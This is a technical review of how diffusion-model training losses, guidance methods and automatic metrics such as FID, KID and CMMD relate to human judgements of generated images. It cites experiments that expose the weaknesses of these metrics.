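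Larger models were generally more sensitive to the alterations and matched people's ratings better. For reflections, though, they were more sensitive but matched the ratings no better. People's ratings of reflections were highly consistent, so random variation in the ratings cannot explain the lack of improvement.

Fukiage also calculated the agreement at each noise level separately. Agreement with people tended to peak while the picture was still fairly noisy, and the models' response to the alterations tended to peak later, when less noise remained. This order held for 20 of the 25 models on faces and for all 25 on scenes. The median distance between the two peaks was 14% of the denoising schedule for faces and 44% for scenes.

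Fukiage suggests that the loss at intermediate noise levels depends on whether the parts of a picture fit together, while the loss at the cleanest levels depends more on fine detail. If so, a loss that heavily weights nearly clean pictures may respond strongly to a change without reflecting how much the change bothers people.

Fukiage also compared these results with published rankings of the models' outputs. Among 11 image models, those that agreed better with people about the scenes tended to rank higher in a public vote on image quality (a rank correlation of 0.83). Agreement about the faces had little relationship with the ranking (0.19). With so few models, adding a few more could change either figure considerably.

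### When better prediction brings closer agreement

Prediction can also help measure how similar two images look. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) built a distance that needs no training data or neural network. A program goes through an image row by row and, at each position, finds the weights that best predict the earlier values from their own neighbours, giving nearby parts of the image more influence. In a region of horizontal stripes, for example, the neighbour to the left would get a large weight.

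The weights at each position form a short description of the local pattern. To compare two images, the program measures the distance between their weights at each position and averages these distances over the image. With 12 neighbours, this metric matched an average of 68.4% of human votes across the six test sets of BAPPS, about five percentage points more than squared error and about one point less than LPIPS.

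Using more neighbours lowered the prediction error and raised the agreement with people in all six test sets. For image classifiers, by contrast, distances eventually agreed less with people as accuracy rose. However, more neighbours also give a longer description of each position, so better prediction may not have caused the higher agreement.

Severo and colleagues also searched for failures by changing noisy images while keeping their distance from an original constant. They found pairs that were equally far from the original according to the new metric, although one image looked clearly closer to it. LPIPS failed in the same way on other images. The researchers caution that good results on small BAPPS patches may not carry over to other tasks.

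Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2021), in *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances*, tested two metrics designed to imitate human vision, one of them a version of SSIM. They measured how strongly each metric responded to small changes in an image by dividing the perceptual distance by the size of the pixel error. With both metrics, this ratio was higher for images to which PixelCNN++, a model that predicts one pixel at a time, gave a higher probability.

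The efficient coding hypothesis, a theory from neuroscience, predicts this pattern. It proposes that the brain uses most of its limited capacity for the things it sees most often. Similarly, a sensor that reports brightness as a percentile is most sensitive where brightness values are most common. Suppose that half of all values fall between 40 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A change of one unit then moves the reading by an average of five percentile points within that range, but by only about half a point outside it.

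This also fits with masking, since errors stand out in smooth regions, which are easy to predict and have a high probability. A high probability may therefore help engineers predict where people will notice a flaw, though it does not show whether the picture looks natural.

Hepburn and colleagues found a similar pattern in autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it. They trained some on artificial data with a known distribution, using squared error as part of the loss. Distances between the codes were more sensitive to changes around common inputs than around rare ones, with correlations of up to 0.90. When they trained autoencoders on natural images, the learned distances also correlated strongly with human judgements of similarity.

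Replacing squared error with a perceptual distance may add little if learning from images already produces distances that resemble human ones. Hepburn and colleagues found that it gave no consistent improvement in common image-processing tasks, except when training data were scarce. They argue that a perceptual distance already reflects which images are common, so a network trained with one on ordinary photographs gets this information twice, once from the data and once from the loss. To show how much information the distance contains, they used it as the loss to train image autoencoders on only random noise.

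## How diffusion models give up likelihood for appearance

A diffusion model's loss adds up its denoising errors at many noise levels, and engineers decide how much each level counts. One weighting amounts to likelihood training, but others produce images that score better on the usual automatic measures. Engineers can also change how a trained model generates images, which alters the images' appearance but not the training loss.

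### One loss with different weights

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, write all the common versions of the loss in one form:

loss = ½ ∫ w(λ) · E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the network's prediction of the added noise ε. E‖ε̂ − ε‖² is the squared error, summed over all the values in the image and averaged over images and random noise. The noise level is λ = log(α²/σ²), where α and σ are the weights of image and noise in the mixture, so λ is high for a nearly clean image. The function w(λ) sets how much each noise level counts toward the loss. Trainers also choose how often each level comes up, but for a given w this affects how efficiently the network learns, not what the loss measures.

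With w = 1 at every level, the formula gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. Researchers who train a diffusion model for likelihood usually minimise this bound.

The table compares it with two popular losses. In the first, the network predicts the noise, and the noise levels follow a standard spacing called the cosine schedule. In the second, flow matching, the network predicts the difference between the image and the noise. Each column is scaled to equal 1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 128 brightness levels, about half the range from black to white.

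| Noise, in brightness levels | Likelihood bound | Noise prediction, cosine schedule | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,550 | 1 | 0.16 | 12 |

Both popular losses almost ignore errors at noise levels too faint to see.

### Why the likelihood bound depends so much on faint detail

The network's error varies with the noise level, even when the loss weights all levels equally. When a mixture is nearly all noise, the network can predict the noise almost exactly, so the error per value is close to 0. When the noise is fainter than the image's own unpredictable grain, the network cannot tell the two apart, so the error per value stays close to 1, the variance of the noise.

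Halving the noise raises λ by 2·log 2. If the error per value is 1, this adds ½ · 1 · 2·log 2 = log 2 nats to the loss, or one bit per value, which is also the amount needed to store one more binary digit of brightness. A digit that separates brightness 117 from 118 can therefore add as much to the loss as one that separates dark from light, and it is usually harder to predict.

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM), Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) measured how much of the loss came from such detail. Their best model of CIFAR-10 photographs needed 1.78 bits per dimension to describe an image to within a typical error of 0.95 brightness levels, and another 1.97 to get every value exactly right. More than half of the loss therefore came from differences that they call imperceptible, though they did not test this on viewers.

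Kingma and Gao describe a similar result from 2018 with another kind of model. Training it on images with 5 bits per colour value instead of 8 made its samples look better, but their colours were less faithful. Kingma and Gao think the coarser images left the model more capacity for the detail that people see.

### The DDPM comparison

In 2020, Ho and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of two losses. The first was the likelihood bound. With their settings, it counts an error at the second-faintest of 1,000 noise levels at least 27 times as much as an equal error at the strongest. The second was a simplified loss that weights all levels equally.

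| Training loss | Bits per dimension on new images, at most | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 3.70 | 13.51 | 7.67 |
| Simplified loss | 3.75 | 3.17 | 9.46 |

The simplified loss made the likelihood slightly worse, by 0.05 bits per dimension or about 106 nats per image, but it cut the FID by three-quarters. Ho and colleagues explain that this loss lets the network focus on the harder task of removing strong noise.

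Their paper also lists an older next-pixel model, Gated PixelCNN, with a loss of 3.03 bits per dimension and an FID of 65.93. Its loss is much better than either diffusion model's, but its FID is much worse. FID and the Inception score are both computed automatically, and no people rated these images. The reversal shows that people could also rank models differently from the loss, but only to the extent that FID reflects what they see.

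*Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) uses a network trained for image quality to remove the strong noise, then switches to one trained for likelihood to remove the faint noise. Moving the switching point changes the balance between bits per dimension and FID. The study did not use human ratings to measure quality.

### Likelihood training on noisy images

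Kingma and Gao prove that a reweighted loss is still a bound on likelihood if the weight never falls as the noise gets stronger, but the likelihood is that of images with noise added to them.

Suppose the weight is 1 for faint noise and 4 for all noise above a chosen level. The loss is the ordinary bound, which has a weight of 1 everywhere, plus three times the part of that bound that covers the stronger noise. That part is the likelihood bound for images that already contain noise at the chosen level, because it leaves out all fainter noise. If the weight rises in more steps, the loss becomes an average of such bounds over many noise levels. The model learns the distribution of images at each of these noise levels, though it is used to generate images with no noise.

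The argument fails if the weight falls anywhere as noise increases, because the sum would then include a negative multiple of a likelihood bound. It holds for flow matching but not for noise prediction with the cosine schedule, whose weight peaks at intermediate noise levels and falls when the noise is very strong.

To test whether this matters for images, Kingma and Gao trained models on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs. They replaced the cosine weighting with one that levels off at strong noise instead of falling. They also tried two samplers, or procedures for generating images. The newer one makes a second estimate to correct each step and spaces the noise levels differently. The table shows FID.

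| Weighting | DDPM sampler | Newer sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction, cosine schedule | 1.85 | 1.55 |
| Weight that never falls as noise increases | 1.68 | 1.46 |

Changing the weighting improved FID by 0.17 with the older sampler. Changing the sampler improved it by 0.30 with the original weighting, even though the network and its training loss stayed the same. Comparing two models by their images therefore also compares their samplers.

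Weightings that satisfy the theorem did not always score better. One version that gave more weight to faint noise scored 1.94, worse than the original. With another network design, the weighting from the table gave a slightly worse FID than one that does not satisfy the theorem. But on photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, a weighting that satisfies the theorem, together with a new training schedule, improved an existing model's FID from 3.54 to 2.99. So good FID scores seem compatible with likelihood training, as long as it gives little weight to the faintest detail. This fits Fukiage's finding that losses tended to agree best with human ratings while a picture was still fairly noisy.

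### A lower loss from averaging several models

In all these comparisons, the loss weights changed along with the results. A cleaner test is to keep the loss function fixed, lower its value and see whether the images improve. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* by averaging the predictions of several networks.

Averaging lowers squared error because the networks' mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose the true noise value is 0.5 and two networks predict 0.9 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean prediction is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.01. The researchers prove that, for networks trained in the same way, adding another to the average never raises the expected loss.

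The researchers trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and four on the FFHQ faces at 256 by 256 pixels. Networks trained on the same dataset had the same design but started from different random values. To generate an image, the researchers averaged these networks' predictions at every step. For comparison, they also generated images by picking one network at random for each image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-10 FID | FFHQ FID |
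|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, average result | 0.0284 | 4.79 | 24.20 |
| Best single network | 0.0282 | 4.65 | 21.7 |
| Averaged predictions | 0.0280 | 4.98 | 23.44 |
| One network picked at random per image | – | 4.93 | 20.36 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging gave the lowest loss but a worse FID than a typical single network. On the faces, averaging gave a slightly better FID than a typical network but a worse one than the best network. Picking a network at random did better on the faces than any single network, perhaps because it preserved the differences between the networks' images, which averaging tends to blur.

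The improvement in the loss is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0005 between repeated measurements, so the evidence for it is the proof and the steady decline in loss as the researchers added networks. FID also varied a lot among the face networks, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The results therefore show only that a small, reliable reduction in loss brought no reliable gain in FID, not that averaging harms images in general.

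When Razafindralambo and colleagues averaged pairs of networks after only a little training, FID improved. With longer training, the improvement shrank and averaging eventually made FID worse, although it still reduced the denoising error. When they tracked a single network during training, its loss on new images fell sharply at first and then levelled off, while FID kept improving. Someone who watched only the loss might have stopped training too early. The study used FID and a related automatic score, with no human raters.

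### Pushing samples away from the learned distribution

Most systems that generate images from a prompt add a step called guidance, which deliberately departs from what the network learned. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the usual version in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the network sometimes receives the prompt with a noisy image and sometimes only the noisy image, so it learns to predict the noise in both situations. At each step of generation, the program asks for both predictions and combines them:

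guided prediction = (1 + s) · (prediction with prompt) − s · (prediction without prompt)

The number s is the guidance scale, and s = 0 gives ordinary sampling. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) uses a scale of 5 for its diffusion models. At that scale, if the network predicts 0.30 for one value with the prompt and 0.25 without it, the guided prediction is 6 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.25 = 0.55. Guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. If 0.30 was the best estimate of the noise, the guided prediction has a higher expected denoising error.

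The formula aims at a new distribution, proportional to

p(x|y) · p(y|x)^s

where p(x|y) is the distribution of images x for the prompt y, and p(y|x) is the probability that an image x belongs to that prompt. The second factor favours images that fit the prompt unmistakably. Suppose half of all dog photographs show a dog so clearly that p(dog|x) is 0.99, while in the other half the dog is small or half hidden and p(dog|x) is 0.5. With s = 5, each clear photograph becomes (0.99/0.5)⁵ ≈ 30 times as likely relative to an unclear one, and clear photographs make up 97% of the output.

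Each of those images might look convincing, but the collection is missing most of the awkward cases. An ideal observer shown one image at a time could use this difference alone to tell real images from generated ones about 73% of the time.

The samples do not follow even this new distribution exactly. The program combines predictions for noisy images, and combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from combining the clean ones and then adding noise. For example, suppose the clean distributions are bell curves with the same centre, and the variance is 1 with the prompt and 2 without it. For s = 1 and noise of variance 1, combining the curves and then adding noise gives a variance of 1.67, while adding noise to each curve before combining them gives 1.50. Razafindralambo and colleagues therefore describe guidance as a heuristic that comes close to its target.

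*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the loss of variety in a two-dimensional example. Guidance removed the points that lay outside the data, but it also gathered the remaining points near the centre.

Guidance can have a large effect on automatic scores. In results that Kingma and Gao collected for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, it improved the FID of the DiT-XL/2 model from 9.62 to 2.27. For their own model at 128 by 128 pixels, guidance slightly worsened the FID, from 1.75 to 1.78, but raised the Inception score from 171 to 190. FID compares whole collections of images, so a loss of variety can cancel out the gain from cleaner images.

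*Guidance Matters* (2026) notes that people often prefer vivid colours, which strong guidance tends to produce. It finds that automatic models of human preference, such as HPSv2 and ImageReward, rate strongly guided images higher as a result. An oversaturated picture can therefore outscore one that looks more like a real photograph.

### Using likelihood to set the amount of detail

*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) introduced density guidance, which controls how probable the generated image is under the model. The same researchers had already shown that the most probable images look like cartoons or blurred photographs. Even within the normal range of probability, more probable images tend to be smoother and have less texture.

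The user picks a number q between 0 and 1. A q of 0.9 asks for an image with a higher density than about 90% of the model's ordinary samples. At each step, the program multiplies the predicted noise by

η = 1 + √(2D) · Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖ε̂‖²

where D is the number of values in the image, ‖ε̂‖² is the sum of the squared noise predictions, and Φ⁻¹(q) converts q into standard deviations of a bell curve. For q = 0.5 it is 0, so sampling is unchanged. For q = 0.99 it is 2.33. In a 32 by 32 colour image, D is 3,072 and ‖ε̂‖² is about as large when the noise is strong, so η is about 1.06. Removing 6% more noise than the network predicted leads to a smoother image, and removing 6% less leads to a more detailed one. The adjustment needs no extra training and no extra runs of the network.

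Karczewski and colleagues apply it only in the noisier part of the process, where density is most closely related to detail. In a model of ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, the correlation between the negative log-density and the finished image's PNG file size reached 84% at an intermediate noise level.

They also explain an older trick with a similar effect: shrinking or enlarging the random noise that generation starts from. Shrinking the noise should raise the density of the final image if a mathematical condition holds. The condition held for 97% of the starting points they tested in a CIFAR-10 model and all of those they tested in the ImageNet model.

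Another version adds randomness during generation while still making the density change as intended. Randomness in the early steps changes the picture's composition, and in the later steps it changes only the fine detail.

The evidence for the visual effect is a set of example images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the ImageNet model, without human ratings. People may well prefer different settings for a portrait and a forest. The network and its training loss are the same at every setting, so the loss cannot help them choose one.

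## How feature-based metrics such as FID compare with human raters

Much of the evidence that one training loss gives better images than another comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rather than from human raters. FID uses the features of an image classifier to compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It is easy to compute and gives each model a single number, so most papers on image generation report it. But its rankings sometimes contradict people's, and a set of images can have an excellent FID without containing anything recognisable.

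### Calculating FID

FID uses Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "seat belt" and "bow tie". *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation. A program runs each image through the network until just before the final classification, where the network holds 2,048 maps with 8 by 8 positions each. The program then averages each map, which leaves 2,048 numbers per image.

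The program then calculates the mean of each number over all the real images, and the covariances, which record how the numbers vary together. It does the same for the generated images. Researchers usually use 50,000 images of each kind. Finally, it compares the two sets of statistics:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the means and covariances for the real images, μ₂ and Σ₂ are those for the generated images, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

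(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The second term means that a model whose images are too much alike gets a worse score, even if each image looks perfect.

If both sets of features have Gaussian distributions, FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them. Freirich and colleagues used the Wasserstein-2 distance to measure realism. The Inception score, which is often reported with FID, uses the same network but no real images. It is high when the network gives one class a high probability for each generated image and the classes vary across images.

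### Different distributions with a distance of zero

Suppose the real values of a feature follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model's values also have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID formula gives a distance of zero. Yet an ideal observer could identify every output as the model's, because a bell curve practically never produces exactly 1 or −1. If we don't assume that both distributions are bell curves, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them is about 0.40.

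Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for any distribution whose values vary and have finite variance, a different distribution exists with the same means and covariances, so the FID between the two is zero.

Chen also produced images that exploit this weakness. A program adjusted the pixels of 512 random-noise images, each 64 by 64 pixels, until the means and covariances of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs that the program had not used. In a repeat with CIFAR-10, the noise images scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

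The noise images had an advantage because the program fitted them to the same reference photographs that Chen used for scoring. The real photographs also had a high FID partly because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features. The experiment shows that a low FID is possible without a single recognisable picture, but not that noise would usually score better than photographs.

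### What human studies found

No ordinary generator makes images like these, so the practical question is whether FID ranks ordinary generators as people do. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 41 models, each trained on one of CIFAR-10, ImageNet, photographs of bedrooms, or the FFHQ faces. More than 1,000 paid participants gave about 207,000 answers in the same task as the HYPE experiments, so a higher error rate meant more realistic images.

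FID agreed well with human judgements on CIFAR-10. On the other three collections, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with the error rate. Much of the disagreement concerned diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network trained to recognise its fakes. People found the diffusion models' images more realistic on every collection except the faces, where the two were about equal, but the GANs often had the better FID.

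FID also depends on how varied the images are, which a real-or-fake test does not measure, so the GANs' FID scores could have come from more varied images. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if n images have nothing in common. GigaGAN, one of the GANs, was much further from real photographs in its variety within each class than most diffusion models were. It still had a better FID, so variety does not explain why FID and human raters disagree.

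FID can also rank two versions of the same model in the opposite order from human raters. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) tested Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its images in steps, against a version of Muse that was stopped early to make its images worse. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters compared one image from each version. Both images came from the same random starting point, so their content matched. Most of the three raters preferred the full model's image in 92.5% of the pairs and the other image in 6.9%. But the version stopped early had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 compared with 21.40 for the full model.

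The researchers calculated FID on images for a different set of prompts, captions from the COCO photograph collection, which could explain part of the mismatch. However, every version they stopped early had a better FID than the full model, so the result does not depend on which early-stopped version is chosen.

FID agreed better with human raters in a study of faces from a single GAN. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, saved 24 versions of the GAN during training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68, and generated 30 faces with each. Twenty people saw these 720 faces and 720 real photographs for 350 milliseconds each and judged whether each face was real. They judged generated faces to be real more often when the version that produced them had a lower FID. In the fitted statistical model, each additional point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%.

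Nierula and colleagues then examined the faces on which FID and people disagreed most. People rejected some that had badly drawn glasses or unnatural skin, although they came from versions with a good FID. They accepted others that had convincing glasses, although these came from versions with a worse FID. The researchers conclude that FID misses such local faults. But FID applies to a whole collection, so all 30 faces from one version shared the same score, and even a perfect measure of the collection could not have identified a single face with bad glasses.

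The participants also disagreed a lot with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30, though they agreed more about the worst faces. In the Muse study, a similar measure was 0.99, probably because the raters saw two images side by side and one was usually clearly worse. With faces shown for a third of a second, a small panel could easily rank two good generators in the wrong order.

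### Features made for naming objects

One cause of the disagreement is the choice of features. The 2,048 numbers come from the last stage before Inception-v3 classifies the image, so they correspond closely to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, none of which is "person" or "face". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one generated portrait to a set of 49,999 others and calculated how sensitive FID was to each region of it. FID was usually most sensitive to regions outside the face, on objects such as bow ties, seat belts and graduation caps.

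If FID depends on such objects, choosing images with the right mix of them should lower FID without improving any image. To test this, the researchers generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, a GAN, and optimised a weight for each image to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities. For comparison, they calculated the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions.

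| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The researchers saw no clear improvement in the images, although a 60% reduction would normally count as a breakthrough. Images with high and low weights contained visible flaws about equally often.

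The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN trained with a classifier that had already learned the ImageNet classes. Its FID on faces was about the same as StyleGAN2's, although its faces were more distorted and people in an earlier study preferred StyleGAN2's. StyleGAN2 also scored better on the distance based on CLIP features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the classifier led Projected FastGAN to reproduce the features that FID measures.

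Averaging over positions may also discard information that people use. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that feature spaces known to match human perception, such as those behind LPIPS, have about six million values per image, partly because they record where each feature occurs. FID keeps only 2,048 values per image. Comparing whole distributions in a space with millions of dimensions would take far more images than anyone can collect.

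### Kernel distances and CMMD

Another possible cause is FID's assumption that features follow a bell curve. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three firmly rejected this assumption. This is unsurprising, because a network that separates 1,000 classes should produce many clusters of features instead of one.

A kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy, does not need this assumption. It uses a function k, called a kernel, that measures how similar two images are:

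distance² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two real images, and y and y′ are two generated ones. The first two terms measure similarity within each collection, and the last measures similarity between the collections. If the collections follow the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With σ = 1, the squared distance between the coin and the bell curve is about 0.044. This kernel gives a distance of zero only if the two distributions are the same.

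The kernel used in the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) lacks this property. It depends only on the averages of single Inception features and of products of two or three features. The coin and the bell curve have the same values for all of these averages, including an average cube of 0, so the KID between them is zero. In practice, KID failed in the same cases as FID. It was slightly lower for Chen's noise images than for real photographs, and it gave the shortened version of Muse the better score.

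Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which combines CLIP features with the Gaussian kernel. For Muse, CMMD matched the raters' judgment, at 0.721 for the full model and 0.951 for the shortened one (lower is better). In another test, they converted Muse's images into tokens, replaced about a fifth of the tokens at random and converted them back. The damage was obvious, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD correctly worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. These tests changed the features and the kernel together, so they do not show which made the difference.

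### How many images FID needs

FID is also too high when the image sets are small, even if both contain only real photographs. If two sets of n values come from the same distribution with variance 1, their means differ slightly by chance, and the squared difference averages 2/n. Squared differences are never negative, so they can't cancel out. Across 2,048 such features, with 512 images per set, they add an average of 8 points to the distance. Errors in the covariances add more.

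In Chen's experiments with CIFAR-10, two separate sets of real photographs had an FID of 121 with 200 images in each set, about 24 with 2,000, and 2 with 25,000. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that FID clearly separated a diffusion model's images from real photographs only with more than 2,000 samples. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID estimate, whereas CMMD was stable with far fewer. They also note that the error varies by model, so which of two models scores better can change with the number of images.

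With enough images, the opposite problem appears. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) compared random subsets of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs with the full set. A subset of 10,000 had an FID of 4.13, and one of 50,000 had 0.85. A program that stored and returned 50,000 photographs would therefore have an excellent FID, although it had learned nothing about the other 96% of the collection.

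### Precision and recall

A user cannot tell from a single distance such as FID whether a model's images look wrong or merely lack variety. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) cites earlier work in which two models had similar FIDs but differed in both image quality and variety. Researchers therefore often report precision and recall as well.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the usual way to calculate precision and recall for generated images. A program draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images. A model that generated only perfect photographs of dogs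 would have high precision and low recall.

This method is weak because the balls can be large and include regions where no real images occur. Vashist and colleagues tested it by damaging 5,000 photographs and comparing them with the originals. Precision and recall both stayed at 1.00 or just below, even when the damage was easy to see. The test is somewhat unfair, because each damaged picture had its own original in the comparison set and only had to stay inside that original's ball. The choice of k also strongly affects the scores. For one generator, precision rose from 0.52 with k = 1 to 0.78 with k = 3 and 0.95 with k = 10.

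Vashist and colleagues suggest measuring distances between images directly instead. Their Chamfer distance has two scores, the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one and the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. By the first score, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 was much closer to real images than the GAN StyleGAN-XL (58.0 against 76.2), although their FIDs were similar (1.92 and 2.09). The researchers did not compare these scores with human ratings, and a model that copied its training images would get a perfect first score.

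### The choice of real images

How FID responds to image quality also depends on the collection of real images used for comparison. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for six collections and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally led to higher scores from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. With more steps, FID improved on the two face collections but got worse on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K, which contain many kinds of scenes.

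Lee and Pak attribute this to how widely the real images are spread in feature space. The spread, measured by the distance from each real image to its 80th nearest neighbour, accounted for about 71% of the differences in FID's trend between collections. On the FFHQ faces, precision alone explained 99% of the variation in FID. On ImageNet, recall explained 95% and precision 69%. With a varied collection, FID can therefore get worse when images become cleaner but less diverse.

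The pattern remained when the researchers used KID or replaced the Inception features with those of DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images. However, the study covered only six collections and one generator, and no people rated the images. Lee and Pak recommend using a concentrated collection such as FFHQ for FID, but FFHQ contains only faces, so it would not help someone evaluate other kinds of pictures.

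### Whether newer features agree better with people

Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) calculated how well several metrics correlate with human error rates on the same four collections. The table gives these correlations. The signs for distances are reversed because a lower distance should go with a higher error rate.

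| Metric | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (Inception features) | 0.96 | −0.37 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| KID (Inception features) | 0.95 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 features | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Kernel distance, DINOv2 features | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Fréchet distance, SimCLRv2 features | 0.37 | −0.52 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| CMMD (CLIP features) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
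| Precision, DINOv2 features | −0.71 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
| Recall, DINOv2 features | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

Changing the features from Inception to DINOv2 made a large difference on ImageNet and the bedrooms, but switching between a Fréchet and a kernel distance on the same features made almost none. For these models, the choice of features mattered much more than the Fréchet distance's bell-curve assumption. Newer features are not always better, though. Those from SimCLRv2, which was also trained without labels, like DINOv2, agreed with people less well than Inception's on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the faces.

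None of these metrics did well on faces. With only nine face models, a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds roughly 0.67, so the data cannot show whether FID or the DINOv2 distance is better on faces. The other columns also rest on only 7 to 13 models.

Precision, which is meant to measure realism, was lower on CIFAR-10 for the models whose images people found more realistic. Recall, which is meant to measure variety, had some of the highest correlations with perceived realism. Stein and colleagues concluded that neither metric measures only what researchers intend it to.

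Instead of using general-purpose features, Ristori and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones. They then combined the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels influenced its decisions. This score had correlations of 0.77, 0.69, 0.96 and 0.90 on the four collections, in the order of the table. It was the only score in their comparison with a statistically significant correlation on all four, and it did far better than the other scores on faces. But it requires training a new network for every generator.

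### Where FID is still useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but still consider it useful for some purposes. A high FID is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and a falling FID is a good sign that training is progressing. When engineers adjust the settings of one model, a lower FID usually goes with better-looking images. The researchers base part of this assessment on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 models, not on a controlled experiment. Nierula and colleagues' results support it for one face generator, but the Muse comparison is a clear exception.

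FID is least reliable for comparing models with different designs or training methods, especially when their scores are close. Among recent models that Vashist and colleagues tested, Drifting-L had a better FID than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48) but did much worse when the distance was computed with DINOv2 features (213 against 139). *FeaTok* (2026) explains its use of a newer metric, FDr6, by noting that some generators have a lower FID than real validation photographs, which score 1.68, although the generated images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

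Ho and colleagues' comparison of two diffusion losses is a fairly good use of FID because the network design was the same and the difference in FID was large. The FID changes in Kingma and Gao's experiments with loss weights were much smaller, so they are weaker evidence that people would see an improvement.

### What human raters miss

A real-or-fake test can favour a model whose images are too much alike. Stein and colleagues compared strongly and weakly guided versions of the diffusion model DiT. People found the strongly guided images more realistic, but those images varied less within each class. The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features was worse for the strongly guided version, so the metric reflected the lack of variety, which the human test could not detect.

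Copying training images improves a model's score with human raters, because a rater who calls a copied photograph real counts as fooled. Stein and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 models reproduced some training images almost exactly. They found no conclusive evidence of exact copying by the models trained on the three larger datasets, but some of the ImageNet and bedroom models produced close variations of training images. These made up less than 0.5% of DiT's output.

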